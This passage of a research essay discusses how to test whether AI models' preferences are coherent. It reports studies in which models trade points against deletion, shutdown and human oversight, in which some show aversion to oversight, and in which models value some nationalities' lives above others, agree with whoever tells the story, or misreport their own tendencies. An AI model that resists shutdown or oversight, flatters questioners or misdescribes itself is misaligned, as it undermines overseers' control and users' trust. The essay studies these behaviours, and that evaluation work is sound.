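and this holds even if the model's answers were a mess. The fact that the published rates for eleven countries agree with one another is therefore no evidence that GPT-4o's preferences do. The evaluator has to measure each rate from its own comparisons. For Japanese and American lives, that means offering 1 Japanese life against 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 American lives in both orders, finding where the answer switches, and then doing the same for the other two pairs in the loop.

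The point where a model's preference switches is often unclear. In an example from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o preferred a car to $1,000 and preferred $10,000 to a car. Offered a car or $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. The researchers interpret this as indifference and show that treating such answers as ties makes the fitted utilities predict better. But these answers only place the value of a car somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000, a tenfold range that is as wide as the alleged difference in value between Japanese and American lives.

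A loop test therefore needs a margin for error. If each of three independently measured rates could be wrong by a factor of 2, the loop as a whole could be wrong by a factor of about 3.3. The rates in the example with X, Y and Z disagree by a factor of 50, which is a clear failure, but a disagreement by a factor of 3 could be due to measurement error.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran a test of this kind with money, where differences add instead of multiplying. They gave six models a description of what someone wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. The models then estimated either the most that person would pay for an item or how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. Each model answered 300 such questions 15 times, each time in a new session.

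If offer B is worth $40 more to the traveller than A, and C is worth $30 more than B, then C should be worth $70 more than A. Ford and colleagues compared direct answers with such sums and with the difference between the two maximum prices.

| What the direct answer was compared with | Comparisons that differed by more than chance | Comparisons where the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers |
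|---|---|---|
| The sum of smaller steps | 6% to 69%, depending on the model | 0% to 4% |
| The difference between two maximum prices | 42% to 88% | 2% to 13% |

No single set of dollar values fitted any model's answers. The best possible set still missed by 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, an error many users wouldn't notice, and by 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. Qwen 3.6 27B failed the tests least often but had the largest error on hotels, so it may have passed more often because its answers were too noisy to prove a conflict.

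These models were estimating someone else's preferences. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to that person however much they have already spent, which is more reasonable for a flight than for a year's rent. The general lesson also applies to trade-offs involving lives. A model might rate C above B by $30, B above A by $40, and C above A by only $10. This ranking would pass every test for transitivity, but the first two amounts imply that C should be rated $70 above A.

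### Money now or money later

The loop test covers trades made at one time, but a system's rates can also change as time passes. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which a delay of n months divides the value of money by 1 + kn, where k is a constant. People's choices often follow the same kind of curve.

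Suppose k is 0.1. Today, $1,070 in 13 months is worth $465 to the system and $1,000 in 12 months is worth $455, so it plans to wait for the larger sum. A year later, it can take $1,000 at once or wait a month for $1,070, which is now worth $973 to it. The system takes the $1,000 and reverses its plan, although it has learned nothing new.

A hyperbolic curve doesn't prove that a system will make the apparent error of abandoning its plan. A system that is unsure how trustworthy the payer is could produce the same curve and still stick to its plan, because a year without a default is a reason to trust the payer more. Mazeika and colleagues measured every delay from the present, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations. An evaluator could test this by asking the model both questions, with the second set a year later and the payer's reliability fixed.

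### Goods that no amount can buy

Some systems seem to refuse certain trades at any price. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered models between €0.10 and €1,000 to accept various inconveniences to a user. It defines the price of an inconvenience as the sum at which a model accepts half the time. For a painful stimulus at 50 per cent of the tolerance threshold, Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude began to accept at €1 to €5, while GPT-4o required almost €150. Mixtral refused every offer that involved pain.

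Mixtral may give avoiding pain lexical priority over money, so that no sum would outweigh any pain, or it may accept pain for €2,000. A finite list of offers can't distinguish the two. A fitted curve also hides the difference, because the exchange-rate formula always produces a finite number, even for a system that would never trade. Evaluators should therefore say whether a reported rate lies within the range of quantities they tested.

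Choices involving risk provide a better test. The continuity axiom, one of the axioms behind expected utility, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of A is high enough, and worse than B when the chance of C is. Suppose A is €1,000 with no pain, B is neither money nor pain, and C is pain without payment. A system that gives avoiding pain lexical priority violates the axiom, because it has to turn down a gamble for the €1,000 even if the risk of pain is one in a billion.

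Few systems are likely to apply that priority consistently. Walking to the bank to collect €1,000 carries a much greater risk of pain than one in a billion. If the system advises the user to go, its advice contradicts the priority it claims, and the evaluator has found an error without deciding how much pain matters relative to money. A system that applied the priority consistently would ignore money in almost every real decision, since nearly all actions slightly change somebody's chance of being hurt.

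Such a system would be hard to live with, but it wouldn't be inconsistent. Lexical preferences can be complete and transitive and can satisfy independence, so they contain no cycle that someone could exploit. They violate only continuity, which many decision theorists regard as a mathematical convenience rather than a requirement of rationality. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that moral rules forbidding an act outright fit into a utility function only if it contains infinite values. A strict refusal to trade is therefore one of the system's ends, unless its own choices under risk contradict it.

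*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found apparent refusals of this kind in choices between transplant patients. Models often wouldn't let a patient's dependent children or drinking habits outweigh the number of serious crimes the patient had committed, but people who answered the same questions would. The paper notes that philosophers have long criticised lexical rules for ruling out such compromises. However, a model can disagree with most people without contradicting itself, and an evaluator couldn't distinguish a very heavy weight on crime from lexical priority without testing much smaller differences in crimes or much larger numbers of children.

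### When numbers stop mattering

In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. A different group answered each version, so nobody had to compare the numbers.

If a system values saving 2,000 birds at $80 and saving 200,000 birds at $80, but would rather save 200,000 than 2,000, its answers conflict and can't all measure what the birds are worth to it. An evaluator who finds the same price for different quantities should ask the system to choose between those quantities directly. If it picks the larger number, it does care about quantity, and the prices failed to reflect that. If it's indifferent, it may have an unusual goal that doesn't grow with the number of birds, such as having made an effort.

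The same check helps interpret exchange rates between lives. If multiplying the number of lives by ten adds 0.23 to the utility, and the noise in a comparison has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model would save ten Americans over one only 68 per cent of the time. If its answers match that prediction, a ten-to-one rate between nationalities mainly reflects its low sensitivity to the number of lives. If it saves the ten almost every time, the same rate is much stronger evidence about how it weighs nationality.

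An evaluator can also test the logarithmic curve against the model's preferences over gambles. On the curve, the step from 1 life to 10 is as large as the step from 100 to 1,000. A model whose preferences over gambles followed the curve would therefore rather save 32 people for certain than toss a coin between saving 1 person and saving 1,000. A model can reasonably choose the coin toss, but that choice shows that the curve describes how its answers to one kind of question vary, and not how much it values lives.

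### Tiny chances of vast rewards

A system can also give too much weight to numbers. Suppose it can have one year of happy life for certain, or give up 1 per cent of its chance in return for ten times as many years. The trade looks excellent, and so does another on the same terms. After 1,000 such trades, the system has about one chance in 23,000 of living for 10^1000 years and will almost certainly get nothing.

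The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas used a series of offers like this to set out a paradox. There are three ways to respond:

- **Take every trade.** The system swaps a near-certain good for a minute chance of a vast one.
- **Stop somewhere.** At some point the system refuses to give up a sliver of probability, however much larger the prize becomes.
- **Approve each trade but reject the result.** The system prefers each ticket to the one before it and the original ticket to the last one, which is a preference cycle.

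Beckstead and Thomas argued that all three are hard to accept. In 2022, Hayden Wilkinson defended the willingness to take such chances, which he called fanaticism. He argued partly that people who refuse such chances at some point may have to let their choice depend on facts it can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt.

Under expected utility theory, a system whose utility grows without limit will stake everything on a remote chance if the prize is large enough. One whose utility has a ceiling will refuse the gamble, whatever the prize, once the chance of winning is small enough. Both responses are consistent, so an evaluator can't call a system irrational merely for accepting or refusing such a gamble.

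Either a preference cycle or a conflict with the system's stated aim would justify the charge of irrationality. An evaluator can look for a cycle by offering the system some of the small steps and then a choice between the first ticket and the last. As an example of a conflict, a system might say it wants to save as many lives as possible on average, but choose to save one person for certain over a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 million people. It should prefer the gamble, which saves ten people on average.

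The evaluator must also check that the system believes the stated odds. A stranger who promises a billion years of happiness is less credible than one who promises a free lunch, and a sensible system will lower its estimate of the probability as the promise grows. The system may therefore refuse the offer because it doubts the stranger, whatever its attitude to small chances.

### Deletion for an extra point

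In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) looked for trade-offs in how models treat their own situation. Eight models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. Their stated goal was to get as many points as possible. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty on a scale from 0 to 10: shutdown, a chance of deletion, human oversight, less computing power or the loss of recent capabilities. In a sixth version, choosing 2 earned free time. The researchers asked each question 50 times at each of the 11 levels.

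The table gives the level at which a model became equally likely to take the third point or give it up. Each level on the deletion scale adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the model's weights will be deleted.

| Model | Deletion | Shutdown | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.5 | No effect found | No effect found |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.9 | Below 0 | 7.3 |
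| GPT-5 | 4.1 | Above 10 | No effect found |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

Opus 4.1 took one extra point when there was no chance of deletion and refused it when there was a 10 per cent chance. This fits both lexical priority for survival and simply valuing survival at more than ten points. The researchers would have had to offer thousands of points to tell these two explanations apart. Sonnet 4.5 accepted a 40 per cent chance of deletion for one extra point, perhaps because it cared little about deletion, didn't believe the threat, or simply followed the instruction to maximise points.

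GPT-4o's figure for shutdown is the clearest sign of an error. Its switching point is below zero, which means the model usually gave up the third point even at level 0, where the prompt says there will be no shutdown. The fitted curve implies that it took the point only about 10 per cent of the time at that level. Turning down a point that carried no penalty makes no sense given the goal in the prompt. The model was probably reacting to the word "shutdown" rather than to the level.

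Mikaelson and colleagues sorted the 48 combinations of model and scenario by how smoothly and strongly the answers changed with the penalty. They judged only five to be meaningfully coherent and found no trade-off in 26. These counts understate how coherent the models may be. A model that doesn't care about losing computing power should take the third point at every level, which they would classify as no trade-off. Sonnet 4.5 went from always taking the point to never taking it as the capability restrictions grew, but they classified this as a weak trade-off because the change wasn't smooth or steady enough.

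The only combination in the top category is Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to capability restrictions. The prompt for that scenario, apparently by mistake, describes level 0 as no shutdown time and level 10 as the longest shutdown imaginable, so it's unclear whether Gemini was responding to capability restrictions or to shutdown.

The researchers also tested whether the models avoided these penalties for their own sake or as a means to earn points. A model seeking points has a reason to avoid deletion, because a deleted model can't play the next round. Announcing that the round was the last should remove that reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed after the announcement. GPT-4o became less averse to losing computing power, as expected if it was seeking points, but more averse to oversight, which had never threatened its points. Sonnet 4.5 took the third point less often.

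For GPT-5, the effect of capability restrictions was no longer statistically significant in the final round. Mikaelson and colleagues treat this as partial support for the idea that the model was protecting future points. However, they asked each final-round question 10 times instead of 50, and the estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16. The smaller sample could explain the loss of significance without any change in the model.

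### Welfare measures against helpfulness

Anthropic's trade-off tests replace points with helpfulness, which its models have been trained to care about. The results differ between Anthropic's models, so an evaluator can't assume that one model's trade-offs will carry over to the next. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, Claude Mythos 5 was somewhat more willing than earlier models to choose extra helpfulness over its own circumstances. But Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as more willing to give up helpfulness for changes focused on its welfare.

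*Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, a commentary on the Mythos 5 results, reports that the model cited a benefit to users in 73 per cent of its choices, compared with at most 48 per cent for other models, and that these reasons seemed to influence its choices. It also describes a dramatic insensitivity to scope, which its author considers a failure of some kind.

That insensitivity limits what such tests can measure. The share of trades in which a model chooses the change to its own circumstances, such as the 25 per cent for Mythos 5.1, is not an exchange rate, which is the amount of helpfulness a model would give up for a particular change. An exchange rate exists only if the model's choices depend on how much helpfulness is at stake. If a model is as willing to lose 20 per cent of its helpfulness as 1 per cent, the slope in the formula for exchange rates is zero and the rate is undefined.

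Anthropic could find out why by asking a model whether it would rather lose 1 per cent of its helpfulness or 20 per cent. A model with no preference between them isn't using the numbers, and the question needs rewriting. A model that clearly prefers to lose 1 per cent uses the numbers here but not when its own welfare is involved, perhaps because it follows a rule that users come first. Anthropic could test how strict that rule is by offering the model a large improvement in its circumstances in exchange for a loss of helpfulness too small for any user to notice.

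## Checking whether a system treats its own inconsistency as a mistake

An evaluator who finds conflicting answers can show them to the system and ask whether it wants to change any of them. If it does, the original answers were probably a mistake by its own standard. Economists have used this test on people for decades, and their results depend heavily on how they present the conflict.

### Savage's correction

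Leonard Savage first faced the Allais choices in 1952, when Maurice Allais put them to him at a symposium in Paris. Two years later, Savage wrote of reversing his preference, "I have corrected an error." He conceded that preferences are subjective and so in one sense can't be wrong, but he thought they could be wrong in a subtler sense.

The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed in 2010 that researchers ask people directly about this subtler sense. In his approach, as *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) explains it, people who revise a choice after learning which rule it breaks are judging their own behaviour irrational, while people who keep the choice regard it as rational. The same choice can therefore be irrational for one person and rational for another. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) similarly defines a mistake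 as a violation that someone would not maintain after understanding what the rule and their choices imply.

This definition suits an evaluator who doesn't want to impose goals on a system, because the standard is the system's own. But it counts someone as rational if they keep a choice only because the explanation confused them, and as mistaken if they change it to please the experimenter. The psychologist Jonathan Baron has also objected to basing norms on evidence about what people accept, because such norms can't be used to measure people's biases. His objection is fair when the test is used to decide what rationality requires of everyone, but it matters less here, where the test only has to show whether a pattern fails by the system's own standard.

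### Arguing with people about their choices

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people Allais-type choices with imaginary prizes. People who broke the independence rule then read Savage's argument for it, and people who followed it read Allais's argument against it. When the participants chose again, breaking the rule was still the most common pattern.

Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated the experiment with 147 people and real money. At first, 60 people broke the rule. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of them to follow it, but 33 of the 87 who had followed it switched to breaking it after reading Allais's argument, so the total went from 60 to 61. Half of the people who switched after reading Savage's argument had initially made the reverse of Allais's choices, a pattern that has no well-known defence. Of the 61 who broke the rule at the end, 50 made Allais's choices.

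The result counts against Savage's view that reflection leads people to his rule. However, 65 of the 147 people changed sides after reading a single argument, so many of them probably had no settled view. An experimenter who had shown everyone only Savage's argument would have found many more "mistakes" than one who had shown everyone only Allais's.

### Letting people choose the rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to avoid this problem by asking people which rules they accepted before showing them any conflict. They told 110 people, mostly undergraduates, that they could either let a rule make certain choices for them or make those choices themselves. Their answers could affect what they earned. The six rules included transitivity and independence. As a control, they also offered the reverse of each rule, such as "if A is preferred to B and B to C, then C is preferred to A", and six meaningless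 rules.

About 85 per cent of participants accepted each standard rule, and about 10 per cent accepted each reversed one. They then chose between gambles picked to provoke violations. Participants who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, a screen showed them each conflict in neutral language, and they could change their choices, give up the rule, do both, or do neither.

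| Rule | Number of violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Gave up the rule | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Transitivity, reversed | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, reversed | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

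In the remaining cases, people changed both, or changed their choices and still broke the rule.

The reversed rules show how much of the revising comes from a general readiness to obey rules. For transitivity, people usually changed their choices to fit the real rule and never changed them to fit the reversed one. For independence, the difference is small, and it disappeared when Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a simpler version online with 500 people. In that version, 31 per cent of violations ended with choices that fitted the rule, both for independence and for its reverse.

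Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. They found that people corrected their choices significantly more often for the real rule than for its reverse with only two rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They then tested the second of these on 451 new participants. People who had accepted and broken the real rule corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent for the reversed rule. The effect appeared again but was much smaller than in the laboratory. More worryingly, 51 per cent of the new participants accepted the reversed rule, so many of them may not have understood what they were accepting.

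### When people keep their violations

Herweg and colleagues changed the design and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They dropped the reversed rules, whose presence might have made the standard ones look better. They also used gambles that gave people a reason to break the rules, such as avoiding regret. In the revision stage, the 237 participants reviewed all their choices related to a rule together, whether or not they had broken it.

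Of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could classify clearly, about 70 per cent were intentional and 30 per cent were mistakes. They counted a violation as intentional if the person kept breaking the rule and didn't accept it at the end, and as a mistake if the person accepted the rule at the end and changed their choices to fit it.

These shares depend on whom the researchers count. Nielsen and Rehbeck counted only people who accepted a rule at the start. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the intentional share for transitivity fell from 73 to 43 per cent. Excluding people who reject a rule removes those most likely to break it deliberately, but including them can make violations look intentional when they aren't. Someone may decline to let a rule make choices for them simply because they prefer to choose, and if they then change nothing, Herweg and colleagues count any violation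 as intentional. About 70 per cent of the violations they call intentional came from people who had declined the rule from the beginning.

The experiments agree more than their headline results suggest. People tend to correct a violation when it has little justification, and to keep it when they see a reason for it, such as avoiding regret. An evaluator should therefore examine the reason for each violation as well as the share of violations the system corrects.

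### A protocol for an AI system

No published study appears to have taken a language model through all three steps of accepting rules, making choices and reconciling the choices with the rules. The experiments with people suggest how such a study could be run.

1. **Ask which rules the system accepts.** State each rule in general terms, and ask whether the system wants the rule to settle its later choices or would rather decide case by case. Mix in reversed and meaningless rules. If the system accepts those too, its acceptance of transitivity means little.

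2. **Collect the choices separately.** Use new conversations that don't mention the rules, and continue only with conflicts that have survived the checks for wording and random variation.

3. **Show the conflict neutrally.** In another new conversation, display the rule, the choices and what the rule would imply. Avoid words such as "mistake" and "inconsistent". Let the system change any choice, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything alone, and vary the order of these options. Include some displays in which the choices already fit the rule.

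4. **Repeat the original questions.** Ask them again in conversations that contain no trace of the correction.

The third step needs many repetitions. If a system changes its choices in 60 per cent of displays with a conflict and 55 per cent of those without one, the conflict explains few of the changes.

### One cycle, three outcomes

Herweg and colleagues used three gambles that can lead someone who fears regret into a cycle. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

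| Gamble | Tickets 1–40 | Tickets 41–70 | Tickets 71–100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €24 | €5 | €5 | €12.60 |
| B | €14 | €14 | €3 | €10.70 |
| C | €9 | €9 | €9 | €9.00 |

Suppose a system accepts transitivity but chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. In a 1991 experiment that used half these amounts, in pounds, 21 of 100 people made the same three choices.

**The system changes its choices.** It might say that it wants the highest average winnings and switch to A over B and B over C, which gives the ranking A, B, C. Or it might reverse only the choice between A and C, which gives the ranking C, B, A and suits someone who wants steady payments. In both cases the system has treated the cycle as an error, but the two corrections imply opposite preferences. The evaluator should record both that the cycle disappeared and which answers changed.

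**The system gives up the rule.** It might explain that it hates to miss a prize several times larger than the one it gets. This would account for all three choices, because in each pair the system rejects the gamble that risks the larger miss in proportion to what it would receive. A could pay €5 when B would have paid €14, B could pay €3 when C would have paid €9, and C could pay €9 when A would have paid €24. The cycle then reflects something the system cares about, and the evaluator can't call it an error by the system's own standard. But as with regret in the Allais choices, the pattern should fade if the system never learns which ticket won.

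**The system keeps both the rule and the choices.** The evaluator should then ask whether the rule has exceptions and whether this is one of them. Gilboa and two colleagues have argued that it can be reasonable to keep both a general rule and a judgement about a particular case that conflicts with it. If the system names an exception, it has narrowed the rule, and the evaluator can test the narrower version. If it says the rule has no exceptions and still keeps all three choices, its answers conflict by its own standard, though the evaluator can't tell which of them is wrong.

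A system may also keep both the rule and the conflicting choices because it didn't follow the explanation. The evaluator can check by giving the system two choices from a new set of three gambles and asking what transitivity implies about the third choice. People probably leave some conflicts unresolved because they are tired. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment that charged $1 for declining a rule, participants left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 65 per cent at their last. A language model doesn't get tired in this way, but a long conversation can affect its answers, so the evaluator should present each conflict in a separate conversation.

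### Models that agree too easily

Language models often adapt to what a questioner seems to want, and showing them a conflict suggests that something should change. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured a related effect with factual questions. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, for the latitudes of cities, then showed it advice that supposedly came from another model. Contrary advice reduced Gemma's confidence about two and a half times as much as it should have, given the adviser's stated accuracy.

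Showing Gemma its earlier answers had the opposite effect. It changed 32.5 per cent of its answers when the researchers hid its first answer, and 13.1 per cent when they showed it. With its first answer visible and no advice, it never changed its answer. The researchers ruled out simple copying by showing that the model usually corrected wrong answers to an easy question when they were presented as its own.

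A revision screen combines both influences, because it shows the system's earlier choices and a rule that contradicts them. Small changes in presentation could therefore make a model look stubborn or compliant. The evaluator should attribute the choices to the system in half the conversations and to another, unnamed system in the rest. The evaluator should also hint in some conversations that the user would prefer to keep the choices, and in others that the user would prefer to follow the rule. If the revisions follow the hint, they don't show what the system itself considers a mistake.

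Consistency training doesn't necessarily remove this weakness. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral arguments that it scored itself. On ambiguous moral dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6 per cent of pairs, down from 14.3 per cent before training. But when the model was given each side's account of a dispute in turn, it tended to agree with whoever was telling the story. An evaluator who had varied only the order of the options would have missed this.

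Some corrections are legitimate. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether four models resisted valid corrections to their own writing and found little or no resistance. They used a program to check whether a draft followed its instructions. No such program exists for preferences, so an evaluator can't tell from the corrected answer whether the correction was good or the system merely complied.

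### Reasons invented afterwards

A system that keeps its cyclic preferences and cites regret as the reason may have made up that reason when asked. *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer* (2025) gives a simple example of models misreporting their own tendencies. Four leading chatbots named their favourite animal ten times each, and 37 of the 40 answers were "octopus". When first asked for their second-favourite animal, they tended to say octopus and then choose crows or ravens as their favourite. They denied that they would have named the octopus if they had been asked for their favourite first.

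The evaluator can test a stated reason by turning it into a prediction. The evaluator first asks the system which gamble it would choose if the result were hidden, then offers it that choice in new conversations. If the system predicts A over B but still chooses B, regret doesn't explain its choice. If it predicts correctly, the reason is more credible, although the system could have predicted correctly even if regret weren't the reason.

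### Models that know the textbook answer

The Allais choices and Savage's reply to them appear in many textbooks, so a model may "correct" itself by reciting the standard solution. This could partly explain why Tak and colleagues found better scores for models that reason before answering.

A model may recognise the structure of the Allais choices even when the amounts and settings are unfamiliar, so a better check is to include a problem that looks similar but contains no conflict. For example, if the $5 million gamble in the second pair pays on 20 tickets instead of 10, someone who takes the certain million in the first pair can choose that gamble without breaking the independence rule. A system that "corrects" these choices to restore consistency is repeating the familiar answer.

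Knowing the literature could also produce violations. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, for a pattern that psychologists found in the 1970s. People often choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but ask a higher price for the unlikely one. The experiment used 28 pairs of gambles and asked each question in a separate conversation.

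The models' choices and prices implied different rankings 48.4 per cent of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 per cent at the highest. Most of the conflicts at the highest settings followed the human pattern. Random variation doesn't explain them all, because at least 27.1 per cent would remain even if the separate answers were paired in the most favourable way. The experiment can't show whether the models share the human tendency or learned the pattern from published examples, and it didn't give them a chance to revise their answers. Its gambles would be a good starting point for the full protocol if the evaluator adds some that don't resemble the published ones.

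### Corrections that disappear

People can remember correcting a choice, but a language model that starts a new conversation without stored memory has the same trained network as before, so it may well repeat its original answers. This doesn't show that the correction was insincere. If a system produces the cycle in nearly every new conversation and also rejects it nearly every time it sees it, the cycle is an error that the system reliably recognises but doesn't avoid. A developer could add the rule to the system's instructions, or have the system review its answers together before anyone acts on them.

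The case is different if the corrections conflict. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) found that chatbots admitted their answers were inconsistent when someone pointed it out, but resolved the inconsistency differently in different exchanges. With the three gambles, a system might settle on A, B, C in half its conversations and C, B, A in the rest. It would agree every time that the cycle was a mistake, but have no stable ranking to replace it. The evaluator shouldn't report either correction as the system's true preference.

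A model's choices may imply that it values some lives more than others, even though it denies this. Showing the model its choices and its denial together would help, but a model that has learned to deny such values out of politeness could also revise its choices out of politeness. The same doubt applies to the finding that extreme exchange rates between lives shrink when models reason. The evaluator should therefore also look for unequal values where nothing obvious prompts the model to disown them, for example by asking for advice on two charities that differ in several ways, including the country they serve. If the advice still favours one country when the charities are otherwise matched, the model's revision is weak evidence that its original choices were a mistake.

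## Judging unusual or objectionable ends, and reporting the finding

Suppose a system prefers saving Japanese lives to saving American ones however the question is worded or ordered. Its preferences form no cycles, its exchange rates pass the loop test, and it keeps its choices after seeing what they imply. The evaluator has no further inconsistencies to check for but, as Andrews stressed, coherent goals can still be terrible. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether such goals can also be irrational.

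### What Hume left open to criticism

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that a desire by itself can't be contrary to reason. On this view, someone who would let the whole world perish to avoid a scratched finger has monstrous priorities but has made no mistake in reasoning.

Hume did allow criticism of the beliefs that go with a desire. Someone may want a piece of fruit only because they expect it to taste excellent, and Hume wrote that "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases". People can also be wrong about what causes what, and so choose means that won't achieve their end. In both cases, Hume blamed the belief and not the desire. A model might recommend a charity that it believes hands out mosquito nets, when the charity closed last year. An evaluator can correct that belief without questioning the model's wish to prevent malaria.

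Tests for cyclic preferences go beyond what Hume wrote, although many of his modern followers accept them. His list of ways a preference can be unreasonable doesn't include inconsistency with other preferences, and someone with cyclic preferences may know all the relevant facts.

Hume also argued that some passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, cause so little inner disturbance that people mistake them for conclusions of reason. An evaluator who calls a model's ten-to-one rate between nationalities "irrational" may be making the same mistake about a moral conviction. The conviction may be entirely sound, but that doesn't make it a finding about the model's reasoning.

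### The man who ignores Tuesdays

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit challenged Hume's view with an imaginary man who makes no factual mistake and still seems irrational. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain next Wednesday, though he doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays. Parfit concluded that the preference is irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to mind a pain less.

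A follower of Hume could argue instead that the man is inconsistent. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. On Monday he would pay a dollar to replace Wednesday's headache with agony on Tuesday, and as soon as Tuesday began he would pay to reverse the exchange. But this conflict is between his earlier and later preferences, so it doesn't settle whether an end can be irrational by itself.

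Sharon Street defended the man in 2009. She removed the conflict by imagining a version of him who is also indifferent to Tuesday pain on Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out her case and a reply to it. Street calls this character Indy. His psychology changes every Tuesday, perhaps because of a strange evolutionary history. Like a Buddhist monk on hot coals, he then feels pain but hardly suffers from it, so it looks sensible for him to schedule painful events for Tuesdays.

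The reply is that Indy cares about suffering, and Tuesdays only happen to be the days when he suffers less. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding pain. In a thought experiment that separates the day from the suffering, a machine can produce any experience, and Indy must choose between intense suffering on a Tuesday, while the machine makes him believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on a Wednesday. Choosing the moderate suffering would show that he was never indifferent to Tuesdays as such, while choosing the intense suffering would make him seem as irrational as Parfit's man.

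The machine shows that Indy is a poor stand-in for Parfit's man, but the claim that Parfit's man is irrational still depends on intuition. Street holds more broadly that an agent's reasons depend on what the agent already values, and nothing this man values counts against his choice. Parfit's supporters can answer that his exception for Tuesdays is arbitrary, like an unexplained exception for Tuesdays in a law of physics. But physicists would reject such a law because it is probably false, and if Hume is right, an end can't be false.

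A preference for Japanese lives raises the same dispute. If the system cannot identify anything about Japanese people that explains the preference, Parfit's argument suggests that the preference is irrational. Street's view implies that the system has made no mistake by its own standards, however bad those standards are by ours.

### Kant's limits on ends

Parfit's example is an argument against a few bizarre preferences. Immanuel Kant made the much larger claim that reason imposes the same basic moral limits on every rational agent. In one version, agents must act only on rules they could also want everyone to follow. Someone who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it relies on other people's trust in promises. If everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them, and the borrower's plan would fail.

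Another version requires always treating people as ends and never merely as means. Kant held that something with a price can be replaced by something else of equal value, but that people have a dignity above any price. On this view, a system that would give up ten American lives for one Japanese life mistakes people for things with a price. Even a one-to-one rate looks suspect if the system treats people as interchangeable, although many Kantians would let a rescuer save the larger of two groups.

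The weak point in Kant's argument is the step from valuing one's own ability to choose goals to valuing everyone's. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who treats a goal as worth pursuing because they chose it must value the capacity to choose, which other people also have. A follower of Hume can reply that an agent may value only its own capacity to choose, just as parents can love their own children without loving all children. The argument also applies only to agents that set their own goals, and it is unclear whether language models do.

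### High intelligence with almost any goal

Strange ends may persist as models improve, because even a very intelligent system might not reject them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal, his term for an end. On this view, a superintelligent system could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible.

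Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Parfit's man could be a brilliant planner, so Bostrom doesn't need to decide whether the man is irrational. Bostrom also allows some exceptions to his orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may not have the memory for a complicated goal, and a system that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

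Hume's theory of motivation supports the orthogonality thesis. If beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, learning more facts need not change what a system wants. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume's theory is false. A strong enough desire could override any motive that comes from a belief. A highly intelligent system might also never form the beliefs that supposedly motivate by themselves, or its workings might be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs and desires.

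*The domain of orthogonality* objects that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, a large share of the combinations of goals and intelligence would be impossible. For example, a system that understood why human lives matter would be unable to remain indifferent to them. Bostrom answers that a system could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts. That is possible, but it implies that a system could outthink every physicist and still be unable to understand one kind of truth. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) adds that Bostrom's replies appeal to the possibility of final goals stable and strong enough to overwhelm everything else.

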